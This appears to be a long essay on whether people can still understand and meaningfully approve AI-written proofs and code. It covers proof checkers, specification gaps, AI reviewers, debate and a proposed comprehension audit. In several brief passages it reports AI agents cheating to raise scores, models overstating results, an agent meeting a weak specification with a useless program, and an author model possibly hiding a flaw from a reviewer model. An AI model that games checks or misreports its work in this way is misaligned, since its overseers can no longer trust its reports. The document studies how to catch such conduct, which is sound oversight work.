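In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that combined a long text with three large computer calculations that ruled out every possible counterexample. The *Annals of Mathematics* sent it to twelve referees, who reported in 2003 that they were "99% certain" the proof was sound but could not verify all the calculations, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

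The 99% measured how confident the referees were, not how many steps they had checked. They had tested many specific claims, found them essentially correct, and become convinced that the approach worked. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015).

By then Hales had started a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check all of it. An international team finished in August 2014, after about 20 years of combined work, and corrected hundreds of small errors. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) repaired the most serious one, which was in a central estimate of the original proof. The referees had missed this error, though they were right about the theorem. The team also replaced much of the original argument, so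 their work confirms that Kepler was right but doesn't show that the rest of the 1998 proof was sound.

### What the checker does and what it leaves to the reader

A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. To prove that 14 is even, an author supplies k = 7, and the checker multiplies 2 by 7. If the author supplies k = 8, the checker rejects the proof. How the author found the 7 makes no difference. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, and each may use only axioms, definitions and theorems that the checker has already accepted.

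The part of the program that accepts or rejects steps is called the *kernel* (unrelated to the chip routines of the same name), and it can be very small. HOL Light, which checked most of the Kepler proof, has a kernel of a few hundred lines, with ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. Other software can search for a proof by any method, however unreliable, because only the kernel can turn the result into a theorem. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel and understand the statement, but doesn't have to trust the half a million lines of the Kepler proof.

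That statement is short: for any packing of balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains the centres of at most πr³/√18 + cr² balls. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the number of balls by r³ gives the share of the sphere they fill, apart from small effects at the edge. This share is at most π/√18 + c/r. As the sphere grows, c/r approaches zero, so the upper limit approaches π/√18, or about 74%. A reader who follows this explanation knows what the checker confirmed, even without knowing why it is true.

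The people who write a formal proof may not fully understand it either. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his theorems. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified its proof in Lean without fully understanding it, according to a presentation from Lean (2026).

Hales and colleagues say an auditor should still run the proof, check that the definitions have their usual meanings, and make sure nobody has added an unapproved axiom. They considered the weakest point in their own proof to be a single statement that someone had translated by hand between two proof checkers. Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that could have let a deliberately deceptive program pass off a false theorem as proved. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk, though that checker may have bugs too.

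### Three AI-written proofs

AI agents now write proofs far longer than the Kepler conjecture proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to turn a known proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. At the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier for code review, one person would need more than 20 years to read it full-time.

According to Anthropic's technical account, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem in that code. The agents wrote the thousands of intermediate statements and checked one another's. This was safe because a badly chosen intermediate statement might be useless but could not make a false conclusion pass the checker. A program also confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose maintainers have checked that the statement translates the theorem faithfully.

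Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who had started a human project to formalize the same theorem, to look at the result. Buzzard would not vouch for it until he saw the code pass the checker. The check ran out of memory on an ordinary computer, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code passed. Buzzard then endorsed the proof, although no one could have read it.

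The classification of finite simple groups is harder to approve because its statement is much longer. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which ran to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that agents directed by the company's staff produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed fixing. One was an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the formal proof takes a different route, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

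To know what Axiom proved, a reader must understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which describe 26 exceptional groups. AI also wrote these definitions. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, Buzzard says he has not met anyone who claims to have checked the exceptional groups carefully. For now, he thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

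The finished proof is itself evidence that the definitions are right, because if a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. However, a definition that was too broad might go unnoticed, since a list with extra entries still includes every group that belongs there. To rule that out, someone has to read the 5,600 lines, about one in every 7,700 lines of the proof.

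The third example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), so the exponent is a shrinking fraction of n as n grows. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

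In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the Lean statement but did not judge the proof. The statement correctly expressed a version of the intended result, with a weaker bound that was still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The theorem overturns a central assumption of complexity theory, but an engineer who approved the algorithm to speed up a real program would have misunderstood what the theorem guaranteed.

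Sometimes a computer-checked proof covers a different statement from the one advertised. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but an approver who knew only that the code had passed the checker could easily have assumed that it covered the main result.

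### A sorting program that returns nothing

Engineers can use the same method on programs. They write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the program meets it. Hales and colleagues mention two large examples, a verified compiler for the C programming language and a verified core of an operating system.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that "the output is in ascending order". The agent writes a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so it counts as being in ascending order. The agent can prove that its program meets the specification for every input, and a proof checker will rightly accept the proof.

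The engineer could add conditions one at a time. The table shows how a useless program could satisfy each version when the input is 3, 1, 3.

| Specification | Useless program that meets it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Return an empty list | (nothing) |
| Also, the same length as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also, every number in the output occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
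| Also, every number occurs as often as in the input | None | 1, 3, 3 |

The last condition was the missing one. The input contains 3 twice and the empty list doesn't contain it at all, so the agent's program now fails the specification and cannot be proved to meet it. Only one output satisfies both this condition and ascending order. But a program that took a year to sort ten numbers would still meet the full specification, which sets no time limit.

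Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. This mistake does little harm, because nobody will be able to prove the statement and someone will look for the reason. The empty list is more dangerous, because a specification that requires too little makes the proof easier.

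Real specifications have such gaps. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describes in slides how an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any input under one gibibyte. Users would want that guarantee, but it doesn't show that the compressed file is any smaller, because a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also meet it. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which covers behaviour outside the theorem.

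A proof checker catches almost all mistakes in the steps of a proof, so for an approver who relies on one, the multiplier used earlier to rate reviewers is close to zero for those mistakes. The multiplier is about 1 for mistakes in the specification unless a person reads the specification, because the checker accepts any valid proof, even if it proves the wrong statement.

### What engineers could prove about training code

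Some useful properties of training code can be stated exactly.

| Property | What engineers would prove | What they would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A faster kernel computes the same function | For every allowed input, old and new results differ by less than a stated rounding error | Whether training can tolerate that error |
| A change leaves the logging module alone | The same events always produce the same log entries | Whether the log covers the right events |
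| The reward ignores the model's written reasoning | Two attempts that differ only in their reasoning always get the same score | Whether the score rewards good answers |
| A new architecture cannot look ahead | Changing later words never changes the predictions for earlier ones | Whether the architecture is any better |

The first property needs a rounding allowance because computers store numbers with limited precision. In common 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A faster kernel usually adds numbers in a different order, so requiring identical results would rule out many good kernels. Someone who understands training has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

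The third property would have prevented the accidental grading of reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test that Redwood Research suggested compares scores on a sample of attempts, while a proof would cover every possible attempt, including rare ones that a sample misses. The simplest approach would be to prove that the code that prepares the grader's input never includes the reasoning. The engineers would also have to make sure that the training run used exactly the code they had verified.

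A proof that the new function divides every score correctly would not have helped the engineer who approved dividing each score by the answer's length, because the model would still have learned to ramble. The engineer needed to ask for proof of a different property, such as that a longer wrong answer never gets a smaller penalty per token. The new function doesn't have that property, but an engineer who thought to ask for it would already have understood the problem.

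Nobody can yet prove that a trained model will be honest. The result of training depends on enormous amounts of data and billions of adjustable numbers, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of honesty to check the model against. If the definition were "the model never asserts anything false", a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would satisfy it. Requiring the model to share what it knows would close that gap, but researchers would then need an exact way to determine what a network knows.

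### The case for proof-based safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part design for extending proofs from software to the effects that AI systems have on the world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

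Testing shows only how a system behaved in the cases someone tried. A proof covers every case within the world model, including those in which a capable AI could tell it was not being tested and would behave differently. Approvers would not have to understand or trust the AI. They would read the specification and the world model, which people could debate in advance, and leave the proof to a checker. Rival companies or governments could each run the check themselves.

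In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such guarantees will not extend to the most serious threats. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. Suppose engineers prove that an AI running a water plant will keep chlorine at a safe level, provided the sensors are accurate to within 2%. If a sensor clogs and reads 30% too low, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees a safe chlorine level. Predicting whether an AI's advice will help someone cause an epidemic would require a model of biology and human behaviour far beyond any that exists.

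Defenders can reply that a world model need not be exact if it is cautious. The engineers could allow for any sensor error up to 50% and accept a less efficient plant. This works for systems with a limited job and few ways to affect the world, but much less well for a general-purpose chatbot. A world model cautious enough to cover everything people might do with the chatbot's answers would rule out nearly every answer.

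The AI-written proofs of 2026 have weakened one practical objection to formal proofs, that they take far too much labour. The Kepler project needed about 20 years of combined work to write half a million lines, and Claude wrote 26 times as many in 11 days. Deciding what to prove has not become easier to the same extent. Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line statement that mathematicians had agreed on for centuries, but there is no comparable statement about a chatbot's effects on its users. For now, proofs are most useful for the narrow properties in the table above, where they could replace much of the line-by-line reading.

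### Relying on an author you cannot check

Long before computers existed, people accepted theorems they had not checked. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this can be rational. Someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to believe that another person does. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Anyone who refused to rely on others in such a field would know much less.

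In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that this reliance depends on the expert's character. The expert has to be truthful, competent, careful and aware of the limits of their competence. A mathematician's track record is evidence of competence. Accountability also helps, since someone who publishes a false proof can lose their reputation. But Hardwig doubted that penalties could replace good character.

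These reasons do not all apply equally to an AI author. A model can build up a long record of correct proofs, but a new version may behave differently, and a record in mathematics is weak evidence of how well the model writes specifications for training code. There is also less reason to assume that an AI is honest. Agents in Anthropic's research experiment cheated when cheating raised their scores, and the models that Epoch AI tested overstated their results. An AI has no career to lose. Its developer can be held to account, but may know no more about a particular proof than the approver does.

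Most of this is irrelevant to the proof itself when a proof checker is used, because a sound kernel rejects false steps even from a dishonest author. Auditors of the Kepler proof were already supposed to assume that its authors might be malicious. Lean's official guide calls for its strictest procedure in high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". Under this procedure, a person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. The software then processes the AI's proof in an isolated environment, replays it outside that environment, and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by de Moura, wants checkers to have no loopholes because "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors".

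The approver still has to trust whoever vouches for the statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, those people are Mathlib's maintainers, and for OpenAI's refutation they include Szeider. They have expertise, reputations and little reason to deceive anyone, so relying on them is the ordinary dependence that Hardwig defended. An engineer who cannot read a specification could rely in the same way on a colleague who has studied it. If the agent wrote both the specification and the proof, and no person has studied either, the approver is again trusting the agent.

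## Reviewers who rely on another AI to explain the change

An approver who can't judge a change alone can ask a second AI to examine it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, 82% of whom had used AI to review code. Among those asked what they used it for, the most common answer (79%) was to understand the change or guide their own review. This help makes approval more meaningful only if people judge an AI's comments on a change better than they judge the change itself.

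### Judging work and producing it

Jan Leike, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well. If the same is true of AI research, people can leave the research to AI systems and judge it with help from other AI systems.

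As evidence from research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and its reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it, yet committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they make the same mistake.

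The principle that work is easier to evaluate than to produce has known exceptions. Leike acknowledges in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. Leike's essay also leaves open whether code is still easier to evaluate than to write when the reviewer can't run it. An engineer approving a reward change is close to that position, because they can run the code to check that it works but can't see its effect on the model without training.

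*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), by the independent AI safety researcher John Wentworth, replies to Paul Christiano, a researcher who is optimistic about delegating work to AI. Wentworth expects that most of the goods in an ordinary house are worse than they need to be in ways the buyer never noticed, because manufacturers have little reason to fix a fault that doesn't affect sales. By the same reasoning, he expects that people who delegate safety research to AI will get work that is bad in ways they don't know to look for.

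A commenter on Wentworth's essay applies this to software. A customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor may be unable to tell whether it does what they wanted or has security holes. Another commenter replies that a good reviewer who finds code too hard to follow will ask for a simpler version. On that view, the danger lies in code that a reviewer feels sure about but has misjudged.

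The forty lines that divided each answer's score by its length were dangerous because the engineer understood them and still missed the flaw. If a second AI had commented that long wrong answers now got a smaller penalty per token than short ones, the engineer could have confirmed this with two divisions and refused the change.

If the second AI had instead reported no problems, the engineer would have had no such shortcut. A person can check a reported flaw by looking at that one thing, but checking a clean report means redoing the whole review, because the report covers every input and every effect on the trained model. Leike's principle works well for reports of flaws, and Wentworth's objection applies to clean reports. Since most changes are sound, most of the reports an approver receives will be clean.

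### CriticGPT and the bugs people missed

OpenAI tested this kind of help with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it had trained to point out errors (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To get code with known flaws, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least some of the time.

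Other contractors then reviewed the altered programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some of the bugs.

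In a separate test on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing its false alarms.

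CriticGPT also examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read its criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when second raters had no criticism to read. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some raters may have believed a criticism that was wrong. The result still suggests that the first raters had missed a good deal.

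The programs in these tests were short and had no connections to other files. McAleese and colleagues warn that real bugs can be spread over many lines and be hard to explain. The flaw in the mathematics example was even harder to find because every line did what the agent intended.

### One adviser or two opponents

An agent that describes its own pull request is arguing for its approval. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied how well people judge an AI's arguments when they can't see the evidence. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read, choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

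Human judges were right 60% of the time without help. They were right 78% of the time when one language model that had read the story argued for a single answer, even though that answer was wrong in half the trials. When two models argued for opposite answers, the judges were right 88% of the time. A tool marked which of the models' quotations came from the story, so the judges had some facts they could rely on.

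Khan and colleagues also used a language model as the judge and varied how persuasive the arguments were. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate when models debated, but less accurate when a single model advised it. A company that asks only the model that wrote a change to explain it is relying on a single adviser. The company could ask another model to make the best case for rejecting the change.

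Code review gives the approver less information than these debates gave their judges, who knew that exactly one of two answers was right. A reviewer isn't given a specific claim to judge, such as "this change will make the model ramble." The opposing model would first have to generate that objection, then support it with evidence as solid as a quotation, such as a failing test.

People may also be losing their advantage over models as judges. In the 2024 experiment, human judges did better than the best model judge, which reached 76% with debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o. Models given human-like personas reached 78.5%. The two experiments used different questions, so they don't measure a trend, but a company can't assume that the person who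 gives final approval is its best judge.

### What AI reviewers catch now

Current AI reviewers can read a whole project, run its code and write their own tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench benchmark's original tests. Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and their own checks.

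The strongest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes and 33 of the 35 correct ones at its default setting. The ratio of those two rates, the multiplier used earlier for human reviewers, is 0.50. At a higher setting that let it think longer, it accepted 25 of the wrong changes. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every setting.

Suppose agents propose 10,000 changes, 200 of them seriously flawed, and an AI reviewer accepts them at Opus's default rates.

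| AI reviewer's decision | Sound changes | Flawed changes | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | 560 | 105 | 16% |
| Accepts | 9,240 | 95 | 1% |

A person could examine the 665 rejected changes closely, and would usually have something specific to check, since most of the rejections in the experiment named the actual defect. But this work would mainly recover sound changes that the AI reviewer had wrongly rejected. The other 95 flawed changes are among the more than 9,000 that it passed, where a tired person is least likely to find them.

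These rates may be too pessimistic. The changes were unusually hard to judge, because every wrong one had already passed a set of tests. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting them may have been reasonable. The first author works on a tool that uses AI reviewers, but the result is unfavorable to such tools. No people reviewed the same changes, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better.

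More encouragingly, Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's own engineers had missed all of those bugs. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it merges.

The estimate doesn't show that Claude could replace the engineers. Suppose people had caught 70 of 100 serious bugs and the other 30 had caused incidents. An AI reviewer that caught a third of those 30 would still have missed 20. The analysis looked only at bugs people missed, so it doesn't show how many of the first 70 the AI would have caught. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of false alarms, which matters because an engineer who had seen fifty mistaken warnings that week might have dismissed the correct one.

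The analysis also covers only bugs that somebody noticed because a website broke. A reward change that makes a model slightly more flattering may never break a website. Anthropic also attributes the faulty code to its engineers, whereas Claude writes most of the company's new code. A Claude reviewer may be worse at finding Claude's mistakes than at finding the engineers' mistakes.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. The developers had found useful remedies for most problems with AI reviewers, such as giving them a project's unwritten rules, but none for relying on AI too much.

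AI had not solved the shortage of time either. Developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because people with the longest queues were the first to try AI. The survey recorded opinions, not missed bugs, so it can't show whether the reviews got better.

### Explanations that persuade

A good explanation should help a reviewer accept correct work and reject mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answer law-school admission questions. An AI about as accurate as a human recommended an answer, sometimes with an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People with the AI's help did better than either people or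 the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further.

These explanations shifted people's response bias without improving their sensitivity. A company that gave them to its reviewers would see more approvals and faster merges, and might conclude that its reviewers understood the changes better.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability*, first released in 2023, that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only as far as it lets that person verify the answer. Drawing an AI's route through a maze lets anyone check whether it crosses a wall. But highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review positive doesn't show that the review is positive.

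An AI could explain the division by length in several ways, all of them true or at least sincere, and only some would help.

| Explanation | How the engineer could check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Each answer now has equal influence, whatever its length" | Read the function | Whether answers should have equal influence |
| "This makes training more balanced" | No clear way, since "balanced" has no exact meaning | Whether the model will improve |
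| "Long wrong answers now get a smaller penalty per token" | Divide the penalty by two different lengths | How much the model will ramble as a result |
| "I found no problems" | Repeat the review | Everything the AI reviewer did not consider |

The first explanation is the most likely to mislead because it is accurate and easy to confirm. An engineer who checked it would have verified something and could feel entitled to approve the change. The dermatology doctors who were misled by cited sources were in a similar position.

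Wrong comments can also add flaws. One developer told Newman and colleagues that AI reviewers sometimes make a comment that "actually makes no sense" but looks reasonable, and that people change working code to satisfy it. Requiring a failing test with every objection would stop many such comments, because anyone could run the test to see whether it fails. This would not work for objections to design, where reviewers increasingly spend their time.

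### When both models make the same mistake

A second AI is most useful if its mistakes differ from those of the AI that wrote the change. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models resembling themselves.

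*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how correlated errors affect the rate at which two reviewers both accept the same false claim. If each reviewer accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, that rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). The table applies the formula to two AI reviewers that each accept 45% of flawed changes.

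| Correlation between errors | Flawed changes that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 20% |
| 0.26 | 27% |
| 0.36 | 29% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 45% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations, for models from different families and from the same family. They tested 15 openly available models on factual claims by reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing different families reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models the rate rose slightly. The reviewers' accuracy matters more than whether they come from different families. If one of the reviewers in the table accepted only 20% of flawed changes, then at a correlation of 0.36 both would accept 16% instead of 29%.

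None of these three studies tested code review, where a reviewer can run the program and get evidence that doesn't depend on any model's output. But asking the same model again is probably a poor second check in code review too. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its reviews, and it reached the same verdict every time.

In the mathematics example, the author model and the reviewer model could make the same error because they share training data. If both had learned from public code containing the division by length, the author model might reproduce it and the reviewer model might not flag it. The paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues that exposed the flaw is also public, so a newer model may have learned about the flaw. Whether a reviewer model flagged this change would then depend on which text had influenced it more, and the approver would have no way to tell which had.

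An author model might also conceal a flaw on purpose, and a reviewer looking for honest mistakes would be less likely to find it.

### Maps of what a change affects

Some new tools try to help people see where a change fits in the whole program instead of judging it for them. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes one that draws a program as a map of its main functions, normally no more than eight, with arrows showing how they affect one another. Parts of the map blink while a coding agent works on them and stay highlighted after it changes them. A developer can click on an arrow to read how the connection works, or on a function to ask for a change.

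Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 developers to use either this tool or an ordinary chat window for three successive programming tasks. Everyone completed the tasks, and both groups scored about the same on the main test of how well they understood the program. Those with the map showed a better understanding of how the program's parts were related, but they also found the work more mentally demanding and trusted the agent less. Lower trust could help an approver, but only if they trust the agent's bad changes less than its good ones, which the experiment did not measure. With eight people in each group, the experiment could also have missed quite large differences.

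The map has two limits as a check. A language model draws it, so any connection the model misses will be missing from the map. It also shows connections within the program, while the most important effect of training code is on the trained model. For the division by length, a map could have highlighted the reward function and an arrow to the training loop. That might have prompted an engineer to ask how training would change, but the engineer would have had to find the answer elsewhere.

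### What the person still adds

When one AI writes a change and another reviews it, the person who approves it can add an independent judgment, which can help even if it is fairly weak. If the AI reviewer accepts 45% of flawed changes, adding a second AI reviewer with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the first's, would reduce the share that both accept to 29%. Adding a person instead would reduce it to 27%, even if that person alone would accept 60% of flawed changes, provided their errors are unrelated to the AI's.

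Real people's errors will be partly related to an AI's, since some flaws are hard for everyone to spot. The bigger danger is that a person reads the AI's verdict first and adopts it. Someone who accepts whatever the AI reviewer accepts leaves the rate at 45%, however clever they are. A company that wants a second opinion from its engineers should therefore sometimes have them examine changes, including ones the AI has passed, before they see the AI's comments.

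Human reviewers also comment on different things than AI agents do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or ways to improve the code, while people also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. Projects adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions, a significantly smaller share than they adopted from people. The agents' suggestions that they adopted tended to make the code longer and more complex, so someone also has to decide which improvements are worth having.

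In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions, such as a change's purpose and design. Those questions were decisive in the mathematics example. An AI reviewer that accepted the engineer's aim would have found that the code achieved it. But once a person had written "wrong answers must not get longer", the AI reviewer could have designed and run the test.

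A person can set such limits only if they know the system well enough to guess what might go wrong, and many engineers get that knowledge from reviewing code. One developer in the study had built an AI review agent but hesitated to let it run unattended every day. The developer explained that reading other people's changes was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

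## A proposal to test what the approvers understand

When engineers stop reading each other's code, a company needs another way to find out whether anyone still understands it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. If those people can't explain the work, the company must not release anything that depends on it until they can.

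The proposal follows from their claim that approval without comprehension is meaningless. Their main argument is that people who don't know what an agent produced are less likely to notice when it has faked a test or left part of a task undone. That is a good reason to want comprehension, but it doesn't rule out other ways of catching such faults.

Regulators already test pilots and nuclear plant operators. But those tests cover machines whose principles engineers understand well. Engineers don't understand the principles of large neural networks as well, so the audit has to specify what people don't need to know.

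### Choosing the work and questioning the people

The auditors examine a *contribution*, a piece of work with one purpose, such as adding a dataset, changing how a model is trained, or running an experiment and drawing conclusions from it. A contribution may include hundreds of pull requests. The people who directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it, no matter how much of it was done by agents.

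Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important, new or suspicious. They read the code, design documents, logs and results without telling the team. If they find good evidence of understanding, or little risk, they can write a short report and stop, unless they chose the contribution at random.

Otherwise they call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to learn what it should already know. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution gets the grade "Unable to Assess", which brings the same restrictions as a failure until the team attends the meeting.

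The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. Contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what the contributors understood at the time.

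For each important aspect of the change, at least one person in the room must be able to answer questions, but nobody has to know everything. The tracing condition for meaningful human control similarly requires only one person who understands. An engineer who approved the change without understanding it would therefore not cause a failure if a colleague could explain it.

### What they must know

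Bodkin and colleagues divide the required knowledge into three tiers. The last column of this table applies the tiers to the engineer who approved dividing each answer's score by its length.

| Required understanding | What it covers | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, and the process behind it | What score does each token get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens? |
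| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | What did the trial run measure? |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Why does the model ramble on some problems and not on others? |

The team would not have to answer the last question. The exemption covers the root causes of a model's behaviour and anything else beyond the industry's usual understanding of deep learning.

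### A fictional audit

The paper includes two invented audits, which Claude drafted and the researchers edited. In one, a team of five has built a program that tries many ways of fine-tuning a model. The program tests each resulting model, combines its accuracy, regression test results and safety score into one number, and sends the best model to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code in six weeks.

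The team looks healthy from outside, since its automated checks pass and someone has reviewed every pull request. The auditors choose it because its output has tripled while its reviewers have been writing fewer comments per line of code.

The team lead describes the program correctly and gives a sensible reason for using a single number, which is that separate requirements had held up too many experiments. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The lead says the program excludes it. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in each missing result with the median from the completed runs. The auditor asks whether an incomplete run has ever won, and the lead doesn't know.

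Suppose the combined number is a plain average. One run scores 88 for accuracy and 90 on the regression tests, then stops before the safety test. If the other runs' median safety score is 90, the program fills in 90 for the missing score. The run then averages 89.3 and beats a completed run that scored 78, 90 and 90, although nobody has tested the first run's safety.

The team passes the design part but fails the implementation part, so the whole contribution fails. The program cannot send any more models to the queue until the team has found out whether an incomplete run ever won, corrected the scoring, and shown the auditors that it understands the code.

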